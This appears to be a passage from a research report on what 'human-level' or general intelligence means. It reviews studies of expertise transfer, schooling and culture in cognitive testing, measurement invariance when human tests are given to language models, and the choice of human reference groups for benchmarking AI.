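The claim that human intelligence is general can refer to one adult's present skills, one person's capacity to learn, or the combined skills of the species. The two sides often switch between these meanings. The remark about Beethoven is about an adult's present skills, and Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is about the capacity to learn. His example of the 747 is about the species, since no single person could design and build an airliner.

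A person's present skills, the skills she could have learned, and the combined skills of humanity can differ enormously in breadth. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) mentions an estimate that high-level expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study. A working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year contains 80,000 hours, enough for eight fields if the person forgets nothing. Suppose there are 500 such fields and she could have mastered any of them. Her present skills would still never cover more than 1.6% of the fields, while humanity as a whole covers all of them at once.

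This example overstates what most people can do. As Yampolskiy points out, very few people can do leading research in quantum physics, so some fields are beyond most people's abilities from the start.

Yampolskiy counts an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. People fail this test, since some animals and programs can do things that people apparently can't learn, and he concludes that "human-level AI" and "AGI" should not be synonyms. Every agent would fail if Yampolskiy didn't limit the test to what agents can learn efficiently. In the environments that Leike and Hutter constructed, an agent's first action can permanently cut it off from all reward, so for every agent there is something that another agent could learn and it could not.

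His distinction between an individual and humanity as a whole is more useful. People can't easily transfer skills to one another, but a developer can, in theory, combine several programs into one system. In 2020, he guessed that a system combining the AI programs of the time would outperform any individual on average across all possible domains, but perhaps not humanity seen as a single agent. The guess is hard to check because the average depends on how one weights the domains. It still shows that an AI system could have broader competence than any living person without matching the breadth of humanity as a whole.

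### How far acquired skill carries over

Psychologists have a lot of evidence that skills acquired by practice are narrow. In one of the best-known experiments, described in *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong club player and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild them from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

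Then they scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon argue that masters see familiar groups of four or five pieces and remember each group as one item, which they call a chunk. A master's short-term memory holds about as many items as anyone else's, but each item contains more on a real chessboard than on a random one, which has few familiar groups.

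That result came from only three players, and later work corrected it. Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments with random boards and found that the strongest group of players remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them, but the advantage was small. On Elo, the standard chess rating, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. Players rated 400 points higher remembered, on average, about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones.

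The pattern extends beyond chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples of chess players, musicians, programmers and others. The correlation between expertise and memory for scrambled material from the expert's own field was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. They think experts recognise small familiar patterns that survive the scrambling by chance. If so, even this remaining advantage comes from knowledge of the field rather than a better memory overall.

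Skill can be narrow within chess too. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. These players did about one standard deviation better on positions from their own openings than on positions from others, so a grandmaster would play only like a master outside their specialist openings.

Studies of established experts leave it unclear whether the experts had unusual abilities to begin with. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, avoided this problem by training an ordinary student, known as SF. He heard random digits at a rate of one per second and repeated them in order. The next sequence was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. After more than 230 hours of practice, SF could recall 79 digits, compared with about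 seven for most people.

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF increased his digit span. On the fourth day, he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he began to treat groups of digits as running times, and his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and knew many race times, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. The digits 896 can't be a running time, so he remembered them as the age of a very old man, 89.6. When the researchers read him random consonants instead of digits, his span was still about seven.

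SF was only one person, but there are similar cases. In a 1929 experiment, two students reached 14 digits after about 50 hours of practice. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* trained two more people with average memories on strings of 80 to 90 digits.

SF's achievement is a problem for both sides of the dispute. He became more than ten times better at remembering strings of digits, a skill that had no value in human evolution, which counts against the claim that people adapt well only to tasks that mattered in human evolution. But he did it by turning the digits into something he already knew, and the improvement didn't extend even to letters.

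Learning researchers distinguish near transfer, in which practice at one task improves performance on closely related tasks, from far transfer, in which the improvement extends to loosely related ones. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example that studying algebra would produce near transfer if it helped with geometry and far transfer if it helped with Chinese. They report a combined analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, covering memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. They found near transfer. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before corrections, and 0.00 after they corrected for unpublished studies and counted only experiments in which the comparison group also did some activity, so that both groups could expect to benefit.

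*Can we enhance working memory?*, however, cites seven meta-analyses that reported benefits beyond the trained tasks, though it also describes serious criticisms of this research. Some of the analyses included experiments whose comparison groups did nothing, and some counted variants of the training exercise as evidence of better memory in general. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a recent review of computer-based training for older adults with mild cognitive impairment, estimated a far-transfer effect of 0.02 at least 12 weeks after training ended. The estimate came from only five trials, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.29, so a small benefit or a small harm is possible.

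These results suggest that an adult's present skills are mostly the ones he or she has practised, plus closely related ones. They don't show that people can learn only a few things. A chess player's training won't help much with Chinese, but the chess player can still study Chinese. The results also come from courses of training, most of them fairly short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of schooling.

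### Why people's test scores go together

One finding seems to point the other way. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common, such as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists have found this repeatedly since Charles Spearman reported it in 1904. They often summarise it with the g factor, a single quantity calculated from many people's scores on many tests.

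The finding is about differences between people, and it could be true even if everyone were bad at most things. Here are invented scores out of 100 for three people.

| | Word puzzles | Multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 2 |
| Ben | 70 | 3 |
| Cara | 80 | 4 |

The g factor is derived from correlations between test scores, so it cannot measure how much of a wider range of tasks people can handle. Scores on two tests can correlate perfectly in a group where nobody can multiply ten-digit numbers, and taking 20 points off everyone's word-puzzle score would not change the correlation. If everybody scored zero on a test, there would be no differences to correlate, so that test could not contribute to the g factor. Chollet makes the related point, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that intelligence tests contain only tasks humans can perform, since others would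 be pointless.

The correlation shows that people's abilities are less independent of one another than their professional skills might suggest. If the correlation between two tests is 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on one (roughly the top 2% of people) would on average be one standard deviation above average on the other (roughly the top 16%). Such a person might well learn a range of subjects faster than most people, but would still have to learn them. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether the cause is one underlying ability or many overlapping ones.

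Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reports that chess masters and expert musicians appear to be more intelligent than average, but that teaching children chess or music has little reliable effect on their other abilities. The effect tended to be smaller in better-designed experiments. People who already do well on intelligence tests are probably more likely to take up chess or music, or to continue with them, which may be why experts can look more broadly skilled than their training has made them.

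Intensive practice on one test can also stop a person's score on it from predicting their scores on others. Chase and Ericsson note that memory span is related to scores on intelligence tests. In an untrained person, a span of 12 digits would be mild evidence of high ability elsewhere, but SF's span of 80 reflected two years of practice with digits.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of skills, because the list of possible skills is endless.

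This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, although they object to his calling it general and using humans as the benchmark. LeCun has expressed a similar view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he suggests that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training.

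Learning speed seems sensible to measure, since people's breadth lies mostly in what they could learn. But SAI is an odd goal for opponents of generality, because a system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would be broader than many definitions of AGI require. Goldfeder and colleagues address this by requiring only that the system be able to adapt to each task, not that it master them all, and by avoiding the word "general".

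Like Chollet's measure, their proposal still depends on the choice of tasks. Tasks outside the human range count only if they have "utility", which is deliberately left undefined.

They also predict that specialised systems will keep outperforming general ones. For example, they say a system built to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. They argue that a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each one. That would follow if a system had to learn every task separately, but they acknowledge that learning tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common and hurt when they conflict. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support, but the theorem gives specialists and generalists the same average over all possible problems, and only testing can show which does better on the tasks people care about.

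## How culture and schooling shape human competence

Everyone could learn far more than they ever do, and what they learn depends largely on where they grow up. A child in Boston learns to read, while a child in a Namibian herding family learns to keep a few dozen goats alive. Most psychological tests resemble schoolwork, so someone who has never been to school may score low because they lack an ability, or only because the test is unfamiliar.

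### Syllogisms and sorting

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to Central Asia, mainly Uzbekistan, to find out whether rapid social change alters how people think. Michael Cole's *Foreword* (1976) to Luria's book describes the campaign to collectivise farming, which was well under way at the time. Luria's *The Making of Mind* lists five groups to compare, including illiterate women in remote villages, whom only female interviewers could visit, and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves.

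In one task, Luria showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which three belonged together. People with some schooling left out the log, because the others are tools. Many peasants refused to leave it out, because the tools are useless without something to cut. Of 26 illiterate peasants, 21 grouped objects only by whether they are used together in practical situations, while all 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped them by category.

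Luria also used syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. He told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many villagers replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. They did better when the statements matched what they already knew. Luria concluded that abstract reasoning develops with schooling and new kinds of work.

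Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole in Liberia, noticed that when unschooled adults justified an answer by the statements in the problem, the answer was nearly always right. Most mistakes came from people who answered from their own experience. This points to a different explanation, that these people may have been able to reason from the statements but seen no point in doing so. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* describes an experiment on this with illiterate adults and adults who had a little schooling. Both groups relied on experience when given only a minimal prompt, but they did much better when the experimenters asked them to think of the statements as being about a distant planet.

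Joseph Glick, a colleague of Cole's, had a similar experience with sorting. Kpelle farmers in Liberia put a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange, and explained that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the items into tools and foods. This is only an anecdote, but the farmers could clearly sort by category and thought it foolish to do so.

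Other differences are harder to remove. *The cultural construction of “executive function”* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which John Gay and Cole asked unschooled Kpelle adults to sort cards that varied in the colour, shape and number of their figures. Everyone understood the task and sorted the cards once. But 35% did not sort them again by a different feature when asked, despite unlimited time and explanations, and 84% never made a third sort.

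Scribner and Cole later tried to separate the effects of school from those of literacy. Some of the Vai, another Liberian people, learn to read and write their own script outside school. They did better on a few tasks similar to what they used the script for, such as solving puzzles in which pictures stand for the sounds of words. But literacy without school made little difference to how well people solved syllogisms, while schooling improved both their answers and their explanations.

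### Arithmetic in markets and classrooms

Arithmetic is a better test of the problem, because the same sum can come up at a market stall and in an exam. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil, and had one to eight years of schooling. The researchers posed as customers and asked 63 questions about prices and change. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on the same numbers and operations.

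The children answered 98.2% of the market questions correctly, 73.7% of the word problems on the formal test and 36.8% of the sums given without context. They had already worked with the same numbers at the stall, so practice should have helped them on the formal test. The children also calculated differently in the two settings. A 12-year-old found the price of ten coconuts at 35 each by working out that three cost 105, six 210, nine 315 and ten 350. On paper, the children tried to follow school routines and often confused the one for addition with the one for multiplication.

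Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling. In the markets, undercover buyers asked for unusual amounts of two goods. In one such purchase, the buyer asked for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard Indian school test, although most had stayed in school long enough to have been taught it.

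The schoolchildren in Delhi, who played seller in a pretend market, had roughly the opposite pattern.

| Correct answers in Delhi | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Real or pretend sales, average of three | 97% | 61% |
| Hypothetical sales, average of five | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, without a story | 45% | 59% |
| Spoken shopping problem, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

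The schoolchildren had pen and paper and unlimited time for the pretend sales. When the researchers took these away in a later round, only 10% gave the right change, while 85% of working children got real transactions right. Many schoolchildren replaced multiplication with long addition or even counting tally marks, which is too slow when customers are waiting.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested other explanations. Paying working children for correct answers made no detectable difference. Encouraging them, or starting with market problems to put them at ease, made them less stressed but no better at subtraction. Working children who still attended school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem.

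"Do not transfer" still somewhat overstates these results. Schoolchildren got almost all the hypothetical sales right when they could write and take their time, so they could apply school arithmetic to selling vegetables. The cleanest comparison gave children addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, either on their own or in a concrete situation. Working children solved 64% of the bare problems and 72% of the concrete ones, while schoolchildren solved 78% and 73%. These differences are real but much smaller than the gap between 97% and 15%, which is also partly due to stallholders rarely needing long division. Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* likewise found that Brazilian sweet sellers who had been to school used limited parts of school mathematics in their work.

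The two groups of Indian children differed in more than their experience of markets. The schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead, and nobody had assigned children to stalls or classrooms at random. The research does show that the choice of test determines which group looks better at arithmetic, much as the choice of weights reversed the ranking in the report's opening example.

### Executive function without school

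Executive function is the mental control that lets people hold information in mind, suppress a habit or switch between rules. Psychologists usually treat it as universal, and some countries use tests of it to assess young children's development. In a standard test, a child sorts cards by colour and must then sort the same cards by shape. In industrialised countries, nearly all three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, while nearly all five-year-olds switch to shape.

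Kroupin and colleagues gave six such tests to 283 children and teenagers in four groups. One group was from the United Kingdom, and one was from the Tsimane people of Bolivia, who had limited schooling and often shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups were from closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. One of these groups attended good schools, and the other had never been to school.

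| | UK | Kunene, schooled | Tsimane | Kunene, unschooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 76 | 70 | 73 | 64 |
| Mean age | 7.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Over-tens who failed to switch rules | none | 1 of 41 | 6 of 31 | 7 of 20 |

At least 90% of each group had sorted correctly by the original rule, so the children who failed to switch had understood how to sort. In another test, children repeated a list of unrelated words. In the UK, 27 of 76 children recalled more than four words, compared with seven of the 207 children elsewhere, who were older on average. Every British child and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. The Tsimane and unschooled Kunene children were much less likely to do this, even after up to four rounds of instructions with examples.

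Kroupin and colleagues doubt that the card test simply measures how far the brain has matured. If it did, a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten would be behind British five-year-olds in brain development, which they find implausible because ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. They imagine a psychologist from the Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, who uses herding as a basic test of attention and finds that children in Boston do very badly.

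This is a good argument against reading the scores as a measure of maturity, but it doesn't show that school caused the differences. The British children had come to a university science event with their families, and the groups differ in wealth, health and much else. The two Kunene groups are the best comparison because they come from the same peoples, though families there may differ in ways that affect which children go to school. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could explain the result on one test, which involved naming as many animals or foods as possible in two minutes.

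Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the same data and found clearer patterns. In the Tsimane and both Kunene groups, older children generally did better on the tests. In the two groups with school results, children with higher test scores tended to be better at mathematics and reading. After adjustment for years of schooling, 17 of the 18 associations were still positive, but only six were statistically significant. Mathematics and reading are themselves school subjects, so we can't tell from this analysis whether the tests predict who will be a good herder.

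In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept that executive function can be both universal and specific to a culture. They argue that researchers should choose tests based on what a child needs to do now or will need to do later. A herding test is appropriate for a Himba girl who looks after cattle. If she is likely to start school, a school-like test is also informative, even if it seems strange to her.

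### How much a year of school adds

Other research has better evidence that school itself raises scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. People who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer, so the paper included only studies that could separate this tendency from the effect of schooling. Some of these studies, for example, compared people who left school just before and just after a law raised the leaving age. An extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points, depending on the method, on a scale that usually has a standard deviation of 15 points.

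Five more years of school would raise a person's score by a full standard deviation if each year added three points and the gains accumulated, but the studies don't establish that they accumulate. Most of the studies also come from rich countries and cover people who already had years of schooling, so they are a poor guide to the difference between some school and none. It is also unclear how much school improves general reasoning and how much it improves the particular skills that the tests use. Still, years of school seem to have an effect that the short training courses in the previous section mostly didn't.

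### Whom psychologists test

Psychologists know little about how people without schooling do on most tests. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) cited an analysis of leading psychology journals which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Many were psychology students. Henrich and his co-authors called people from such countries WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that they are often unusual by world standards.

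In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari were barely affected. If even judgments of length can vary this much between cultures, a result from one university is weak evidence about people in general.

The gap is particularly large for executive function. Kroupin and colleagues cite a list of 26 studies that tested executive function across cultures. Only three included places with limited schooling, and in two of those, at least three quarters of the people were literate.

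Test designers noticed the problem with language long ago and tried to produce "culture-fair" tests. In the best-known examples, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, people complete patterns of abstract shapes, with no words involved. But scores on these tests have changed too fast for the tests to be independent of culture. James Flynn reported in 1987 that Dutch military recruits had gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's test in 30 years. Genes don't change that quickly, and the recruits' grandparents had not been mentally disabled. Gains elsewhere were also generally larger on pattern tests than on vocabulary tests.

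A test without words still requires people to follow an arbitrary rule about meaningless shapes because a stranger has asked them to, and this is the most school-like part of the exercise. The Kpelle card sorters had trouble with it even though they had nothing to read. Replacing the shapes with familiar objects can help, but it doesn't always solve the problem. If the imaginary Himba psychologist turned herding into a video game, Boston children would do better than they would with live goats, but the game would still test a skill they had never needed.

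Nearly all the children in the groups Kroupin and colleagues studied could follow a rule, copy a gesture and recall a short list of words, so these differences don't mean that cultures have separate kinds of mind. *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling* (Wray, Kowalski and colleagues, 2020) found that different tests of executive function in three low- and middle-income countries appeared to measure a single underlying ability, and that scores were related to schooling.

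Exact arithmetic is one of the clearest cases of a learned skill built on a shared ability. The Mundurukú of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers above about five. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) found that Mundurukú adults and children could compare large groups of dots and estimate their sums about as precisely as French people could, but had trouble with exact subtraction once the numbers went beyond four or five.

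Unschooled people also outdo educated ones at tasks they practise. Carraher and colleagues cite Gay and Cole's finding that unschooled Kpelle traders estimated quantities of rice far better than educated Americans did.

### When equal scores mean equal ability

Psychologists have a precise condition for comparing groups by a test, called measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

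P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability).

The condition requires only that the test relate to the ability in the same way in both groups. Their average scores can differ, because one group may really have more of the ability.

In an invented example, people are either strong or weak at arithmetic, and group B is less used to written tests than group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
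| Chance that a strong person answers a question correctly | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that a weak person does | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the group that is strong | 40% | 80% |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |

Group A's average score is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%, and group B's is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The averages are equal, even though group B has twice the proportion of strong people. If the test were as familiar to group B as it is to group A, group B would average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

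Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers look for failures of invariance in the pattern of answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a common model in which the answer to question *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × *ξ* + noise.

Here *ξ* is the underlying trait, *λ*ᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, and *α*ᵢ is the starting level. Researchers estimate *λ*ᵢ and *α*ᵢ in each group and check whether they match. If only the loadings match, the test has a weaker property called metric invariance.

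The invented test has this weaker property. Strong people outscore weak ones by 50 percentage points in both groups, so the test distinguishes them equally well within each group. But strong and weak people alike score 20 points lower in Group B. This is also why Niebaum's conclusions and those of Kroupin and colleagues can both be right. A test can pick out the better performers among Tsimane children and still be useless for comparing their average with British children's.

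### Human tests and language models

The same condition applies when one of the groups is AI systems. Many developers and researchers have given language models intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and professional exams, and have often described the results in human terms. Sühr and colleagues think this is a mistake unless someone first checks that the test works the same way for models. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

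Test scores can be misleading. On a personality questionnaire, for example, people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses some of the ratings, so that agreeing with "is quiet" lowers the score for sociability. If a program answers 4 to everything and the scoring reverses half the statements for each trait, its average on every trait is (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3. Average human scores in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would look like a fairly ordinary person.

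Sühr and colleagues closely examined the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for the model.

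A reader could fairly give that experiment little weight on its own, because 100 runs of one old model are not much like 100 people. The model also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 statements, so the analysis had to exclude them. And a personality questionnaire has no correct answers, so the failure of invariance there doesn't settle whether it would also fail on an arithmetic test. The stronger argument is that anyone who says a model's IQ score means the same thing as a person's has to supply the evidence. That claim assumes invariance, and there is no good reason to assume it between people and language models when it often fails between groups of people.

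Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, asked whether psychometric test scores predict what models do. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the results with the models' behaviour on related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users to test for racism, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

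Most models answered the questionnaires about as consistently as people when the researchers reworded the statements, and models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed many answers. One small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. The scores also predicted behaviour poorly. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores even tended to behave worse.

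One likely reason is that developers train models to reject openly sexist statements, and this training may not affect how the models word a reference letter. Jung and colleagues used only one task for each trait, and they measured attitudes rather than abilities. They also didn't test invariance directly, because the usual methods need a sample of individuals and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Their results do show that models' scores can be related to one another as people's scores are, even when they aren't related to behaviour in the way people's scores are.

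A test can record success at a task without measuring any trait that people and models share. If a model answers 90% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and a group of students answers 60%, the model did better on those questions, whether or not it has anything like a student's understanding of chemistry. Sühr and colleagues largely accept this for comparisons between models, and agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking them. They go too far when they call exact accuracy figures "essentially meaningless", because such a figure is still a correct count of the answers on the questions given, even if it poorly predicts the score on new ones.

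The reply works for conclusions about tasks close to those on the test, but not for the conclusion that the model would also be good at running a laboratory. We make that kind of inference about students because people who know the answers tend to have other skills that the exam doesn't test. A model may not have those skills. As an example, Sühr and colleagues note that after the news that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, an American judge punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented.

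A comparison of breadth should therefore, where possible, test both AI systems and people on the tasks in question instead of inferring their success from a score on something else. The street sellers in Recife got only 36.8% of sums right when these were presented without context, and anyone who used that figure to predict how they would handle customers would have badly underestimated them.

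## Which humans to compare AI with

Even when people and AI systems are tested on the same tasks, the result can depend heavily on which people are tested. Evaluators use the term "human baseline" for the measured performance of a stated group of people, the reference group, on the same tasks and under stated conditions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a town can read Portuguese, and an AI system reads it better than 50 of them. The system also reads it better than the 900 people who can't, so it is at the 50th percentile of Portuguese readers and the 95th percentile of the town.

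### Adults who have the skill

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems mostly by the percentile they reach among adults who have the relevant skill, rather than among all adults.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
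| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

A system built for one task is rated on that task. Deep Blue, for example, is Exceptional at chess, and AlphaFold is Superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the exact share, but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because individual people aren't consistently good at everything.

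Comparing AI only with people who have the relevant skill suits questions about jobs, since an employer who needs a translator chooses among people who can translate. But the comparison group then changes with each task. A general system at the Competent level would match the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting. If one adult in 50 has each of three unrelated skills, only one in 125,000 has all three, and only about one in a million is in the top half of skilled people at all three, so "Competent" understates how rare such breadth is. The label fits better if the tasks are ones that nearly every adult can do, such as following a story, because the comparison group is then nearly everyone. Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open, so it isn't clear how demanding the level is.

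Researchers can also easily lose track of the reference group. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw.

### Educated adults

*A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a "well-educated adult". This standard covers abilities that well-educated people frequently have and explicitly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. It suits the question of whether an AI system has the ordinary range of human mental abilities. It leaves out specialist know-how and people with little schooling.

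However, the standard is a list of tasks rather than the measured performance of a group of people. Its sample general-knowledge questions ask about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing a figure) in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. If 70% knew each answer, and knowing one made a person no more likely to know another, only 34% would know all three. A perfect score on the whole list may therefore be well beyond the typical well-educated adult.

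Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with the measured performance of a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, such as a US high school diploma. They want to sample widely, but they set these limits because they also want to know how well AI will do in real situations, which call for abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education.

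This excludes a large part of humanity. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*, 61% of young people worldwide completed upper secondary school in 2024, and 28% did in sub-Saharan Africa. The rate covers only people three to five years older than the official age for the final grade, according to Our World in Data's *Completion rate in upper secondary education* (2025). The share among older adults is probably lower, because the worldwide rate was 37% in 2000, according to Education International, a federation of teachers' unions.

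If 60% of adults qualify for the sample and everyone else would score below its median, a system at that median would outperform the 40% who don't qualify and half of the 60% who do, or 70% of all adults. This is an extreme case, since plenty of people without a diploma would beat the median on some tests, but a claim about "the median human" could be off by these 20 percentage points.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world population instead. They define the difficulty of a question as

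*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate for each kind of ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p* from the results and demographics of a smaller group. They tested this by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a public reasoning test, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true TIMSS results was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared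 with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results, so the models made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate. This is discouraging because TIMSS covers dozens of countries and is closer to the method's intended use. The world population is the right reference group for claims about humanity, but nobody has good data on it yet.

### Experts and the best person

Comparisons with working experts suit claims about professional or scientific work, but they leave out nearly everyone. They are also informative only if the experts know the right field, since a doctorate in physics is little help with a question about cell biology. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, matched its questions to each participant's specialty. About three quarters of the participants had doctorates.

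*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 experts on eight research problems in AI. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code. For each problem, the paper compared a model's average over six attempts with the best attempt by any expert who tried it. Despite this disadvantage, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, who needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

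"The best expert" here means the best of the few who tried each problem. Each problem had at least two experts, and three on average if each expert tried only one problem. The best of *n* people drawn at random from a group is on average at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of that group, or the 67th percentile for two people and the 75th for three. The experts weren't drawn at random, so these percentiles are a rough guide. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn's result is better evidence that the model beats a good expert than that it beats the best in the field.

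Larger samples have a milder version of the same problem. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) measured how close individual people and GPT-4.5 came to a group's average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 participants, or 553 of them when it had to give whole-number ratings as they did. But if one person in 185 could beat the model, a random sample of 555 people would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. In a country with 50 million adults, one in 185 is about 270,000 people.

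Comparing AI with the best human requires finding that person. Chess has ratings and tournaments for this, but most tasks have nothing similar. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile of a sample to its maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

### The composite human

The best person at one task is rarely the best at another, so a system that has to beat the best human at every task is competing with a composite human assembled from different people's scores. Using the median score on each task as the standard also creates a composite human, though less obviously.

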